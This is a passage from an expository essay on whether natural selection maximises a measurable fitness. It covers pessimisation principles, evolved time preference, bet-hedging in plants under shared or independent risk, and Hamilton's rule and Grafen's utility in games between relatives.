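| The juvenile death rate alone, or the age at maturity in proportion to T | ln(b/μA) / T | 3.2 |

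The last quantity in the table is the highest juvenile death rate at which a type can still replace itself, found by setting R0 to 1 and solving for μJ. Animals that mature at 5.0 can withstand a rate of 0.42, and those that mature at 3.2 can withstand 0.46. When the early maturers fill the habitat, crowding raises the juvenile death rate above what the late maturers can withstand, and the late maturers die out.

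The same reasoning applies to A and B. When crowding kills only newborns, A needs half its newborns to survive to maintain its numbers and B needs a third, so B wins. When crowding acts on every age, A needs half its members to survive each year and B needs 58 per cent, so A wins. In each case the winner is the type that can live in worse conditions. Whenever selection maximises some measure of an organism's ability to cope with its environment, it also minimises the quality of that environment. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle, or *Verelendung*, the German word for immiseration.

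Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, state exactly when evolution maximises anything. There must be a score ψ for types and a score φ for environments such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

A rare type grows whenever its own score, ψ, and the environment's score, φ, add up to more than zero. If crowding kills only newborns, ψ is the logarithm of the uncrowded R0 and φ is the logarithm of s. If crowding affects every year of life equally, ψ is the uncrowded r and φ is the logarithm of q.

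Such scores need not exist. Suppose that a crowd of A tramples newborns, while a crowd of B spreads a disease that kills at every age. B can then invade a population of A, multiplying by 1.22 a year, and A can invade a population of B, multiplying by 1.15, so the types end up coexisting. B's success would require ψ(B) to be greater than ψ(A), and A's success the reverse. Evolution is therefore not maximising any property of the types.

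Metz and colleagues think such cases are normal. In the 1996 paper they suggest that life-history models so often have a maximised quantity because the modellers, knowingly or not, built them that way. In *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes, unrelated population dynamical details* (2008), Metz, Mylius and Diekmann add that knowing the maximised quantity is little help in predicting what a biologist would see in the field. Species with high adult mortality should mature early if crowding only delays maturity, and late if it kills juveniles. If crowding lowers the birth rate, age at maturity should not depend on adult mortality. These patterns do not correspond to the three maximised quantities.

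This is a serious problem for the claim that some number inside an organism matches its fitness. An internal number that matched R0 would match fitness in a species where crowding kills only newborns, but not in one where it also kills adults. Matching ρ instead would not solve the problem, because although ρ always predicts invasion correctly, it is zero for every established type in a steady population.

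### Ariew and Lewontin's objection

The philosopher André Ariew and the biologist Richard Lewontin go further, arguing in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004) that the reproductive rates used in population genetics do not measure Darwinian fitness. Darwinian fitness is how well an organism's traits suit it to its conditions of life, and it is meant to explain why some organisms do better than others. Population geneticists use reproductive rates to predict which types will increase. In their view, the two concepts belong to different schemes of explanation, and neither can be converted into the other.

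Types A and B illustrate the objection. B loses to A in an empty habitat, where all of B's daughters survive, but wins in a habitat where crowding kills most of them as newborns. B wins there even though its body has not become any better suited to its surroundings.

One reply is that fitness depends on both the organism and its environment. Metz and colleagues propose "one master fitness concept", ρ(X, E), where X is the type of organism and E is the environment. The ranking of two types can change with E without paradox, just as one boat can be faster than another in calm water and slower in waves. They acknowledge that the concept assumes large populations, and that biologists may need inclusive fitness instead where an animal deals with the same few neighbours all its life.

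*Fitness: static or dynamic?* (Takacs and Bourrat, 2021) describes another reply, from Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey. On their view, an individual's fitness depends on all the lineages it might found, each weighted by its probability and followed into the very long run. This makes fitness an objective property of the organism again, and nothing that happens during the organism's life can change it. But Pence and Ramsey say that their formula covers only cases where population density has no effect, which excludes crowded habitats. Takacs and Bourrat add that biologists usually want to know what will happen within about a hundred generations, and that a measure defined over infinite time may not predict this.

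The first reply is better because it keeps the predictions and explains the reversals, but it does little to support identifying values with fitness. An organism carries its internal scale from an empty habitat to a crowded one, so for its values to match its fitness, that scale would have to change as the population did.

### Fisher's weights on present and future offspring

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher worked out in 1930 how the change should go. Let m(y) be the number of daughters a female has at age y, and l(y) her chance of surviving from birth to that age. Her reproductive value at age x, in a population growing at rate r, is

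v(x) = Σ e^(−r(y−x)) · [l(y)/l(x)] · m(y), summed over all ages y from x onwards.

The middle term is her chance of living from x to y. The first term discounts later births. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, explains that a gene's success depends on its share of the population, and one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. In a population that doubles every year, a daughter born next year adds half as much to that share as a daughter born now.

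Suppose that a one-year-old who is sure to survive can have two daughters now or three next year. Breeding now is worth 2. Waiting is worth 3 if the population is steady, 1.5 if it doubles each year, and 3.75 if it shrinks by a fifth each year. The two choices are equally good when the population grows by half each year, which is also the rate at which A and B grow equally fast.

Like growth, the risk of death makes a later daughter worth less than an earlier one. If S is the mother's chance of surviving the year, a daughter next year is worth S/λ of a daughter now. This weight is 1/2 in an uncrowded population of A, where everyone survives and λ is 2. It is also 1/2 in a steady population of A where crowding kills half of every age group each year, because λ is then 1 and S is 1/2. But if crowding keeps the population steady by killing only newborns, S and λ are both 1, so the weight is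 1. Daughters born this year and next face the same danger at birth, so that danger doesn't favour breeding earlier.

### What patience would have to track

Economists call the rate at which someone discounts later benefits a rate of time preference. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, derive the rate that selection would favour from the Euler–Lotka equation, which fixes a type's growth factor:

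1 = Σ λ^(−y) · l(y) · m(y).

If a female gives up one expected daughter at some age, she needs λ/S expected daughters a year later to keep λ unchanged, where λ is the population's yearly growth factor and S is her chance of surviving the year. The yearly discount rate is the logarithm of λ/S, which equals the population's growth rate plus the individual's death rate.

To match fitness, then, an animal's impatience would have to rise when its population grows and when its own risk of death rises, but ignore deaths that fall only on newborns. An animal that became more impatient whenever it saw many carcasses would get this wrong, because the age of the dead matters as well as their number. Density alone is also a poor guide, because crowding that stops growth by killing newborns should make adults more patient, while crowding that stops it by killing all ages should leave impatience unchanged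 in a population of A.

Robson and Robalino show that a type able to adjust to such changes would outgrow one with a fixed rate, provided the environment gives a reliable signal and changes rarely enough for the population to settle down between changes. They also point out that the population would have to experience each environment repeatedly for selection to build the mechanism for adjusting.

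### Rogers's two per cent

In 1994 Rogers, an anthropologist, used this kind of reasoning to predict human impatience. He assumed that selection had finished its work on time preference, so that people are indifferent between options that do not affect their fitness. He then considered a mother who gives up a small benefit so that her daughter can receive one a generation later, when the daughter will be as old as the mother is now. Since they are the same age when it counts, their reproductive values are equal. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying a given rare gene of her mother's, so her benefit must be twice as large. If populations barely grew in prehistory, a benefit must double over one generation to be worth waiting for. With a generation of 28.9 years, the rate is

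ln 2 / 28.9 = 0.024,

or about 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term real interest rates.

His model also predicts how impatience changes with age. Something that helps a woman survive matters less to her fitness once she has fewer births ahead of her. Using birth and death rates from populations without modern family planning, Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit she will receive at 40 about half as much as the same benefit now. The discount averages 3.2 per cent a year, but it is 5.9 per cent for the first five years and 0.7 per cent for the last five. Children under about 12 should discount slowly, young adults fast and older adults at rates in between. Mortality hardly affects the results. Life expectancies of 20 and 80 years give similar curves, because a steady population with more deaths must also have more births.

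Economists usually expect people whose discount rates fall with delay to change their minds, as when someone resolves on Monday to diet on Tuesday and then eats cake. Rogers's rates do not imply such reversals, because they depend on a person's age at the time of the benefit. The discount between ages 40 and 45 is nearly the same whether a woman considers it at 20 or at 35, so her ranking of benefits at those two ages does not change as they approach.

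Rogers cites as evidence high crime rates among young adults and studies in which students discounted the future quickly and people near retirement did not. The pattern fits the argument, but poverty and inexperience could also produce it.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept that reproductive value underlies the utility function but reject most of what Rogers builds on it. Their simplest objection is that many same-age gifts are possible. A 20-year-old mother can save for a newborn daughter for 20 years, and a 30-year-old mother can save for 30. For a benefit to double over those periods, the yearly rates must be about 3.5 and 2.3 per cent. No single interest rate can make both gifts just worthwhile, so most such gifts will not happen and therefore cannot determine the interest rate.

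They also argue that Fisher's formula is the wrong measure here because it counts all daughters as equal. In their example, people live for at most three years and have an income only at age 2, when they can save some of it for their newborns. Daughters of two-year-old mothers therefore start richer than other daughters and survive better. An organism whose internal scale matched Fisher's formula perfectly would overlook this advantage, save too little, and lose out to one that saved more. The correct measure is the share of the distant future population that descends from each kind of individual.

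Later models differ on how patience changes with age. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, find that the young may be "too impatient" and the old "too patient". *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across life, whereas in Rogers's model they rise from childhood to a peak in early adulthood. Assuming that selection shaped human patience is evidently not enough to determine whether children or young adults should be more patient.

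### Growth, death and catastrophe

Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start from the individual's own lifetime and derive a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality. To explain how selection could have acted on foragers' patience when they could rarely store or borrow food, Robson and Robalino argue that adults fed the young for years, in effect making them a very large loan.

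The rule seems to give too low a number. Average population growth over the 1.8 million years that Robson and Robalino consider must have been very close to zero, since even a tiny steady rate would have produced an impossible number of people. That leaves only mortality, at perhaps 2 per cent a year for adults, while most estimates from outside the laboratory range up to about 5 per cent.

Robson and Samuelson close the gap with disasters that strike everyone at once, which reduce long-run growth more than the same average risk would if it struck people independently. The discount rate then exceeds the sum of growth and mortality, and it may no longer be constant. Robson and Robalino illustrate the effect's size using birth rates based on those of the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. If women have 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45 and nobody dies before 45, the population grows by 5.5 per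 cent a year. Ordinary deaths reduce that growth by about 2 percentage points. A yearly 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that only 3 per cent of people survive would remove the rest. Because these deaths strike all ages alike, they do not change the trade-off between early and late births, and the discount rate remains 5.5 per cent.

The argument is ingenious but depends on who dies. If the surplus births ended in infant deaths instead, the population would be just as steady and the women just as fertile, but selection would favour a discount rate of only 2 per cent, the rate of adult mortality. The same difference between the two kinds of crowding determined whether A or B was favoured. The case for catastrophes is also weak. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago and stayed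 there for about 100,000 years. One long bottleneck does not show that catastrophes killed nearly everyone once a century on average, although they are right that such brief events might leave no trace in the geological record.

Carefully run experiments often find discount rates well above 5 per cent. Robson and Robalino suspect that these experiments partly measure how hard people find the choices. If so, the results do not refute the theory, though lower rates would not have confirmed it either. They propose testing instead whether people are less patient today where their ancestors had high death and birth rates. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Swedes were among the most patient and Egyptians were impatient, but Robson and Robalino lack the ancestral birth and death rates needed to tell whether this fits the theory.

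## Plants in good and bad years

An annual plant sprouts, sets seed and dies within a year, so its success depends heavily on that year's conditions. Suppose a risky type leaves an average of 3 seedlings in good conditions and 0.5 in bad ones, and good and bad conditions are equally likely. A safe type leaves an average of 1.4 in either. The seedlings come up the following year, and there is room for all of them. Which type spreads depends on whether all the plants have good or bad conditions in the same years.

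The plants' luck is independent if, for example, some seeds happen to land in moist hollows and others on dry slopes. Then, in a large population, about half of the risky plants do well every year. The risky type multiplies by the arithmetic mean of its two results, (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, and outgrows the safe type.

If all the plants share the same weather, the whole risky type triples in a good year and halves in a bad one. One good year and one bad year together multiply the risky type by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the safe type by 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The risky type's average yearly growth factor is the geometric mean, √(3 × 0.5), or about 1.22. After five good years and five bad ones, a single risky plant has about 8 descendants and a single safe plant has about 29.

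Comparing expected numbers of descendants gives the wrong answer here. Even with shared weather, a risky plant's expected number after ten years is 1.75¹⁰, or about 269. This average is high because a few lucky runs produce enormous numbers. Ten good years in a row would produce 59,049 descendants, but the chance of that is about one in a thousand. But the risky type has a 38 per cent chance of being ahead of the safe type after ten years, and only about 7 per cent after a hundred.

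In both situations, a single plant has an even chance of good or bad conditions, and its offspring number has the same probabilities. But selection favours the risky type in one situation and the safe type in the other. A utility function over the plant's own offspring number must rank the two options the same way in both situations, so it cannot match fitness in both. The same is true of any other rule that uses only the plant's own odds.

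The arithmetic applies to both plants and animals, though plants have no feelings to guide them. Okasha (2011) points out in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* that choice, as biologists use the word, requires only flexible behaviour, so a seed can "choose" whether to germinate this year.

Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population maximising expected logarithmic utility will almost certainly outgrow one with any other preference. The result fits plants that share the same weather, since logarithmic utility favours the safe type. But a plant with logarithmic utility would also choose the safe type when each plant's luck was independent, and its descendants would then fall behind in number.

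### Individual and shared risk

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asked which attitude to risk selection would favour. In a fixed environment, where only individual luck varies, selection favours the type that maximises expected offspring. If each bundle of goods an animal might consume leads to a certain expected number of offspring, that number serves as the bundle's utility, and the animal should maximise expected utility. In this setting the numerical claim could be true, although the choice of unit and zero would be arbitrary.

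When the environment also varies, there is a more general criterion, which Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, sets out. If environment s occurs with probability πₛ, and Mₛ is the average number of offspring that the type's members have in it, the type's long-run growth rate is

Σ πₛ · ln Mₛ, summed over all environments s.

Luck that is independent for each plant averages out within Mₛ before the logarithm is taken, but shared luck makes Mₛ itself vary, which lowers the average of its logarithm. The risky plants' rate is ln 1.75 = 0.56 when their luck is independent and (ln 3 + ln 0.5)/2 = 0.20 when they share the weather. The safe plants' rate is 0.34.

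The type that selection favours is therefore less averse to individual risk than to shared risk. Robson shows that its choices can violate expected utility theory, and that it may choose a gamble that is worse at every level of luck. Suppose one gamble gives a plant 3 or 0.5 offspring with equal odds, depending on weather that all the plants share. Another gives it 2.9 or 0.4 at the same odds, but each plant's luck is independent. The second gives a plant fewer offspring whether its luck is good or bad, yet in the long run its type multiplies by 1.65 a year instead of 1.22. Selection therefore favours the second gamble, though someone watching one plant would take that choice for a mistake.

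The result depends partly on how the model treats time. Robson and Robalino report that Robatto and Szentes found no difference between individual and shared risk in a model where births and deaths occur continuously at rates that do not depend on age. In such a population, growth at successive moments adds up, so only the average rate matters. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the difference generally returns when fertility and mortality depend on age, although individual risk is not always better.

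Experiments by Oprea and Robalino provide some evidence that people distinguish between the two kinds of risk. Participants did so even though they shared outcomes only with others in the laboratory. Few researchers would have looked for this without the theory. But the result does not show that selection under shared weather produced the preference, since people may have other reasons to care whether they win and lose together.

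### Seeds that wait

Many desert annuals do not sprout all their seeds in the first suitable season. The ecologist Dan Cohen explained this in 1966 as insurance against bad years. Suppose that a fraction g of a type's seeds germinate each year, and that each of these produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A seed that stays in the soil survives the year with probability s. The type then multiplies by

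gY + (1 − g)s in a good year, and (1 − g)s in a bad one.

If Y is 10, s is 0.8 and half of all years are good, a germinating seed leaves 5 seeds on average and a dormant one leaves 0.8. A type that maximised the expected number of seeds would sprout them all and die out in the first bad year. A type that sprouted 90 per cent would last longer, but it would multiply by about 9.1 in good years and 0.08 in bad ones, and so would shrink by about 15 per cent a year in the long run. The best fraction is about 46 per cent, which gives growth of about 47 per cent a year. In general, if p is the chance of a good year, the best fraction is

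g = p − (1 − p) · s/(Y − s),

so long as this is above zero. When good years are very productive, g is close to p.

Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average success in return for less variation between years. The model predicts that species with more variable yields should keep more of their seeds dormant. Lawrence Venable found this pattern in a long-term study of winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert, published in 2007.

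Bet-hedging can also occur through chance differences between individuals. Robson describes an example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan. Winters are snowy or clear with equal probability, and an animal must grow its winter coat in autumn, before it knows which is coming. In the extreme version, an animal survives only if its coat matches the winter, white for snowy or dark for clear. A type that always grows the same colour dies out in the first winter that doesn't match. If each animal turns white with probability one half, half of the type survives every winter. With three young per survivor, the type would grow by 50 per cent a year.

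An individual gains nothing by randomising, because its chance of survival is one half with either coat. Valuing its own survival would therefore give it no reason to randomise or not, and would not explain why the randomisers win.

In an example Robson takes from Theodore Bergstrom, selection favours individuals that lower their own chance of survival. Squirrels that gather enough nuts for a long winter have a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn. Those that gather only enough for a short winter have a 3/4 chance, but they all die if the winter is long. If long winters come with a small probability α, the fastest-growing type stores for a long winter with probability 3α.

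Suppose one winter in twenty is long. Then 15 per cent of the squirrels should store enough food for a long winter. Each of these has a 50 per cent chance of surviving until spring, whereas a squirrel that stores less has a 71 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.75). A squirrel that cared only about its own survival would always store less, and a type made up of such squirrels would die out in the first long winter. The type would also die out if each squirrel took the action with the highest expected number of offspring.

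When plants share the same weather, a type can also do better by mixing the two strategies. If 34 per cent of its plants take the risk and the rest play safe, the type multiplies by about 1.94 in good years and 1.09 in bad ones. Its geometric mean is 1.46, higher than that of either pure type.

### Caring about how others do

Since the value of a gamble depends on what happens to others, perhaps an organism's utility should too. The most direct candidate is ln Mₛ, the logarithm of the type's average success that year, whose expected value is exactly the type's growth rate. But one plant among thousands barely changes the average, so this utility would give it almost no reason to choose one option over another. The plant's small effect on ln Mₛ is proportional to its own offspring number divided by the average, so that ratio is a more useful candidate.

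When luck is independent, the average is the same every year, and a plant that maximises the expected ratio simply maximises its expected offspring. It takes the risk, as it should. With shared weather, the best choice depends on what the others are doing. If all of them play safe, the risky option scores

(3/1.4 + 0.5/1.4)/2 = 1.25,

and the safe option scores 1. If all of them take the risk, the safe option scores 1.63 and the risky option scores 1. The two options score the same when 34 per cent of the plants take the risk, which is the mixture that grows fastest. An offspring is worth more in a bad year because it makes up a larger share of the next generation.

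A utility that depends on others' outcomes can therefore restore the match in both situations, though only in a limited way. At the best mixture every plant is indifferent between the options, so something other than its utility has to make it take the risk 34 per cent of the time. The score also does not reliably predict whether a whole type will spread. In a population of safe plants, a rare plant that takes the risk scores 1.25, but a type that always took it would multiply by only 1.22 a year, more slowly than the safe plants.

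An animal would also need to know how many young its neighbours had. If it knew only that it had three of its own in a good season, it could not tell whether it should play safe next time.

### Pessimism and other reasons to play safe

Selection could instead make an animal misjudge probabilities while it goes on valuing offspring in proportion to their number. An animal that gave bad years a weight of 71 per cent, when their true probability was 50 per cent, would value the risky option at

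0.29 × 3 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 1.22,

which is its geometric mean. It would rightly choose the safe option when everyone shared the weather.

Economists describe such choices with rank-dependent expected utility. They rank the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, they replace the true probability θ of doing at least that well with a weight w(θ). A person is pessimistic if w(θ) is never higher than θ. In the example, a good year has θ = 0.5 and w(θ) = 0.29.

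The evolutionary argument for pessimism is that an animal can more easily learn the average effect of an action on its survival and fertility than the long-run effect on its descendants. If it chooses by the average, it overrates actions whose results vary from year to year. When the variation is small, with mean M and variance σ², growth is approximately

ln M − σ²/(2M²).

The second term lowers growth whenever there is variation. Pessimistic weights also lower the value of a variable option, so they correct the error in the right direction.

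Ruth Mace and Alasdair Houston studied a human parallel in northern Kenya, where herders choose between goats and camels. Goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for their heavier losses in drought, but herders there prefer mixed herds and shift strongly towards camels once they are wealthy enough. A herder who compared only average returns would keep only goats, but a household that does this has an estimated 0.4 per cent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with nearly 70 per cent for one whose herd is mostly camels.

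Such cases show that caution is beneficial, but not that it comes from distorted probabilities. A herder with accurate probabilities and a strong enough aversion to very low consumption would choose the same herd. The argument for pessimism excludes this explanation by assuming that an animal values outcomes only for their immediate effects on survival and fertility. Pessimism would also be a mistake if luck were independent between individuals, because the animal would still value the risky option at 1.22 and pass up growth of 1.75.

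Experiments on people give mixed support for uniform pessimism. People usually give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, but uniform pessimism predicts this only for the bad ones. The estimates are hard to interpret because a curved utility function and distorted probabilities can have similar effects on choice.

Okasha thinks the distinction between these two causes of caution matters in evolution as well as in economics. Suppose one foraging site always yields 5 units of food, and another yields 9 or 1 with equal probability. An animal may do better at the steady site because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. Similarly, the professional gambler in a story by Bengt Hansson takes one copy of a book over an even chance of three copies or none because he has no use for spare copies, not because he minds the risk. But even if the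 number of offspring rises in proportion to food, the steady site can be better when all the animals have their poor days at the same time.

In orthodox expected utility theory, all caution comes from the shape of the utility function. Rival theories allow an aversion to risk itself, for example by letting the weights on outcomes differ from their probabilities. Okasha argues that the quantity that natural selection maximises has the same structure as the quantity maximised in these rival theories. The plants that all experience the same weather support his argument, because an offspring produced in a bad year counts for more than the probability of that year alone would imply.

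Caution can arise even when it brings no advantage in fitness. Robson describes a theory by Juan Reboreda and Alex Kacelnik in which animals remember large rewards less precisely than small ones. In a simple version, an animal remembers a reward of 2 as anything from 1 to 3, a reward of 4 as anything from 2 to 6, and a reward of 0 exactly. It recalls one value for each option and chooses the option with the higher value. Offered a choice between a certain 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4, it chooses the certain reward 53 per cent of the time, though the averages are equal. A similar argument predicts that animals will gamble on delays. An observer who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that the animal disliked risk.

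### Fitness as a propensity

Shared weather also causes problems for the definition of fitness as a propensity to leave offspring. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Brandon measured this propensity by an organism's expected number of offspring, which is 1.75 for the risky plant and 1.4 for the safe one regardless of the weather. He later added a correction for variance but did not specify it exactly, because it depends on the population.

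In *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Pence and Ramsey (2013) object that this replaces one definition with an endless list. It also misses effects that appear only in later generations. For example, some fruit flies carry a mutation that doesn't change how many offspring they have but makes all those offspring sterile.

Their own long-run measure replaces the list with a single formula. If N(t) is the number of descendants alive at time t, and E again means the average over chance events, the organism's fitness is

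F = exp( lim (1/t) · E[ln N(t)] ), as t goes to infinity.

When the plants share the same weather, F is 1.22 for the risky type and 1.4 for the safe type. If each risky plant's luck is independent, F for the risky type is 1.75, provided the line of descent survives. The formula therefore gives the right answer in both cases. When results vary little and there are no delayed effects, it reduces to the expected number of offspring.

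Brandon had objected to earlier long-term definitions of fitness, arguing that selection acts in each generation and cannot respond to the distant future. Pence and Ramsey reply by comparing fitness to the half-life of uranium, which describes what will happen over a very long time, although each atom decays because of its present state. This is a good reply, since a long-term measure can summarise short-term causes without implying that selection responds to the distant future.

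One of their examples is less convincing. They argue that an organism that always has one offspring is fitter than one with an even chance of none or two, because the second organism's line will almost certainly die out. This is true of a single founder's line, but the type does not become less common on average. If a thousand such founders have independent luck, about 86 per cent of them have no living descendants after ten generations, while the rest have about seven each on average, so the type still has about a thousand members. Fitness as a property of an individual's line can therefore differ from fitness as a prediction of which types spread.

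Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, doubt that any single number can serve every purpose biologists use fitness for. Summarising a set of probabilities as one number loses information. For example, a fair die and a die that lands only on one or six, equally often, have the same average, 3.5.

Their more serious objection concerns permanent changes. They imagine a game in which a player bets on heads, and a die determines which of two coins is used. One coin nearly always lands heads and the other nearly always tails. If the die is rolled before each toss, the player wins about half the time in the long run. If it is rolled only once, at the start, the player wins nearly always or hardly ever, and the average of one half describes neither outcome. In the same way, if the climate turned permanently good or bad, the risky plants would triple every year or halve every year,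 and 1.22 would be wrong in both cases. Pence and Ramsey exclude such changes by assuming that the odds stay the same over time, so the objection limits where their formula applies but does not refute it.

Measuring fitness over a longer period, in which the environment changes back and forth many times, creates another difficulty. Doulcier and colleagues illustrate it with peppered moths, whose dark and light forms are camouflaged on different trees. The trees may darken and lighten repeatedly over such a period, but mutation will also turn some descendants of dark moths light and some descendants of light moths dark. Eventually the long-run growth rates of the two lines converge, and the measure no longer distinguishes the two types. At the extreme, a period long enough to average over changes in the atmosphere would give mammals and cyanobacteria the same fitness.

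Doulcier and colleagues therefore recommend measuring fitness over a period long enough for the relevant environments to recur but short enough for mutation to be negligible. Invasion fitness, measured over ecological time, can meet both conditions. But the choice of period can change which plants rank as fitter. The risky plants are fitter over a run of mostly good years, while the safe ones are fitter over a century of ordinary weather. An internal scale that matched fitness over one of these periods could fail to match it over the other.

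## Games between relatives

Many animals affect one another's success directly, whereas plants that share the same weather do so only through their numbers. How much a nestling eats, for example, depends on how much its siblings take, and those siblings share many of its genes. Economists call a situation a game when the result of one individual's choice depends on what others choose. An animal in a game cannot simply pick the outcome it likes best, so it is less clear that selection would make it behave as if it were maximising anything.

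Okasha notes that people mean several things when they call an organism an agent. In the philosophy of mind, an agent acts on beliefs and desires, which most organisms don't do. Economists require only that an agent's choices be consistent enough to maximise some utility function, and researchers have looked for such consistency in rats, pigeons and insects. The arguments about relatives use the economists' sense, so they concern as-if goals and the behavioural claim.

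### Hamilton's rule and Grafen's argument

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how selection could favour helping others at a cost to oneself. Suppose a gene makes its bearer give up c offspring so that a partner gains b. The gene spreads if

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness between the two. Relatedness measures how much more often helpers have helpers as partners than non-helpers do:

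r = Pr(partner helps, if the actor helps) − Pr(partner helps, if the actor does not).

Relatedness, r, is 0 when partners meet at random and usually 1/2 for full siblings. Suppose an animal that helps a full sibling has 1 fewer offspring, and the sibling has 4 more. If b is the sibling's gain, then rb is 2, which is greater than the helper's loss of 1, so the gene for helping spreads.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, separate Hamilton's rule, which is about genes, from his second idea, that individuals will behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Behavioural ecologists often rely on the second idea to interpret what they see in the field, but it does not follow from the rule. Hamilton calculated an individual's inclusive fitness by taking its own offspring, subtracting whatever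 its neighbours' behaviour contributed, and adding the effects of its own behaviour on its neighbours' offspring, multiplied by relatedness.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the idea rigorously in a project he calls formal Darwinism. He treats an organism as an agent that chooses, from the phenotypes open to it, one that maximises some quantity, and he proves links between this imaginary choice and changes in gene frequencies. Paternotte (2020) explains in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that the links hold whatever the quantity is. In 2006 Grafen applied them to social behaviour and found that the quantity maximised is approximately inclusive fitness, provided that the effects of different individuals on one animal's fitness simply add up.

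This condition often fails. Two animals hunting together may catch more than twice as much as one alone, or less than twice as much, and then the value of one animal's help depends on what the other is doing.

### A bonus for mutual help

Suppose that organisms meet in pairs with a relatedness of 1/2, and each has inherited a fixed tendency to help or not to help. Helping adds 4 to the partner's payoff and subtracts 3 from the helper's. If both help, each gets an extra 0.8. The payoffs count offspring above or below a common baseline. The table also gives two utilities that a player might be maximising.

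| Who helps | Player's payoff | Own payoff plus half the partner's | Grafen's 1979 utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Only the player | −3 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Only the partner | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who values its own payoff plus half its partner's will keep helping a partner that helps, since it values the outcome of helping at 2.7 and the outcome of not helping at 2.5. Mutual help is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

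Selection does not preserve mutual helping. When a non-helping type first appears among helpers, half its members meet each other and get 0, and the other half meet helpers and get 4. Non-helpers therefore average 2.0, compared with 1.8 for helpers, and spread. They keep their lead at every frequency, and it grows to 0.6 as helpers become rare. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium for players with this utility, because helping a non-helper scores −1 and refusing scores 0. The utility therefore allows both mutual helping and mutual refusal, but selection leads only to mutual refusal.

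Without the bonus, the utility and selection favour the same behaviour. When helping costs 3, both favour refusing. Helpers earn 1 and rare non-helpers still earn 2, while the utility is 1.5 for helping a helper and 2.5 for refusing one. If the cost falls to 1, both favour helping. Helpers then earn 3 and rare non-helpers 2, while the utility is 4.5 for helping a helper and 3.5 for refusing one. Okasha and Martens prove that the two always agree when costs and benefits are additive, because the advantage of helping is then rb − c in both payoff and utility.

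The bonus causes a mismatch because it takes two players to produce it. When both partners carry the gene for not helping, each loses one bonus, so the pair loses two. But each player counts all of its own loss and half its partner's, so together they count three lost bonuses. A penalty for mutual help also causes a mismatch. If helping costs 1.2 and two helpers get in each other's way so that each loses 1, selection leads to a stable mixture with 60 per cent helpers, whereas players who valued their own payoff plus half their partner's would help 53 per cent of the time.

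Biologists can make Hamilton's rule exact again by replacing b and c with B and C, which are statistical averages of the effects of helping in the current population. In the game with the bonus, B is about 4.53 and C about 2.47 when nearly everyone helps, and they are about 4.27 and 2.73 when almost no one does. Half of B is less than C in both cases, so the rule correctly predicts that helping will disappear. Okasha and Martens argue that B and C still cannot be part of an organism's goal, because they change as the population evolves. If the goal may change whenever gene frequencies do, it is trivial to say that organisms behave as if they had a goal.

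### Acting as if the partner would do the same

The last column of the table comes from a 1979 paper in which Grafen analysed contests between relatives. If V(i, j) is the payoff from doing i when the partner does j, the utility is

U(i, j) = r · V(i, i) + (1 − r) · V(i, j).

The player considers only its own payoff, but it gives weight r to what that payoff would be if its partner did the same. With the bonus, helping a helper scores 1.8 and refusing scores 2.0. These are the average payoffs of helpers and of rare non-helpers, so the player refuses exactly when selection favours refusing. Okasha and Martens show that this utility matches selection for every size of bonus or penalty, including cases where selection leads to a mixture. Paternotte extends the proof to all games with two players and two actions.

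Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, arrived at the same formula by letting selection act on preferences instead of actions. In their model, people meet in pairs, and each chooses whatever maximises their own utility without knowing the other's preferences. Their material payoffs determine how well each kind of preference spreads. People with the same preferences meet more often than chance would produce, perhaps because they are relatives or come from the same place. An index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency, much as r does. *Homo moralis* has the utility

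U(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where x is the person's own strategy, y is the other's and π is the material payoff. The weight κ is the "degree of morality". At 0 the person is selfish, and at 1 they do what would be best if everyone did likewise, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

They find that selection favours a κ equal to σ. When a rare mutant plays x in a population that plays y, it meets its own kind with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x). People whose κ equals σ already choose the strategy that maximises this payoff, so the mutant can at best equal them. The theorem assumes that these people have only one best reply to each strategy. When σ is above zero and payoffs depend on what the other person does, selfish people lose out in many situations.

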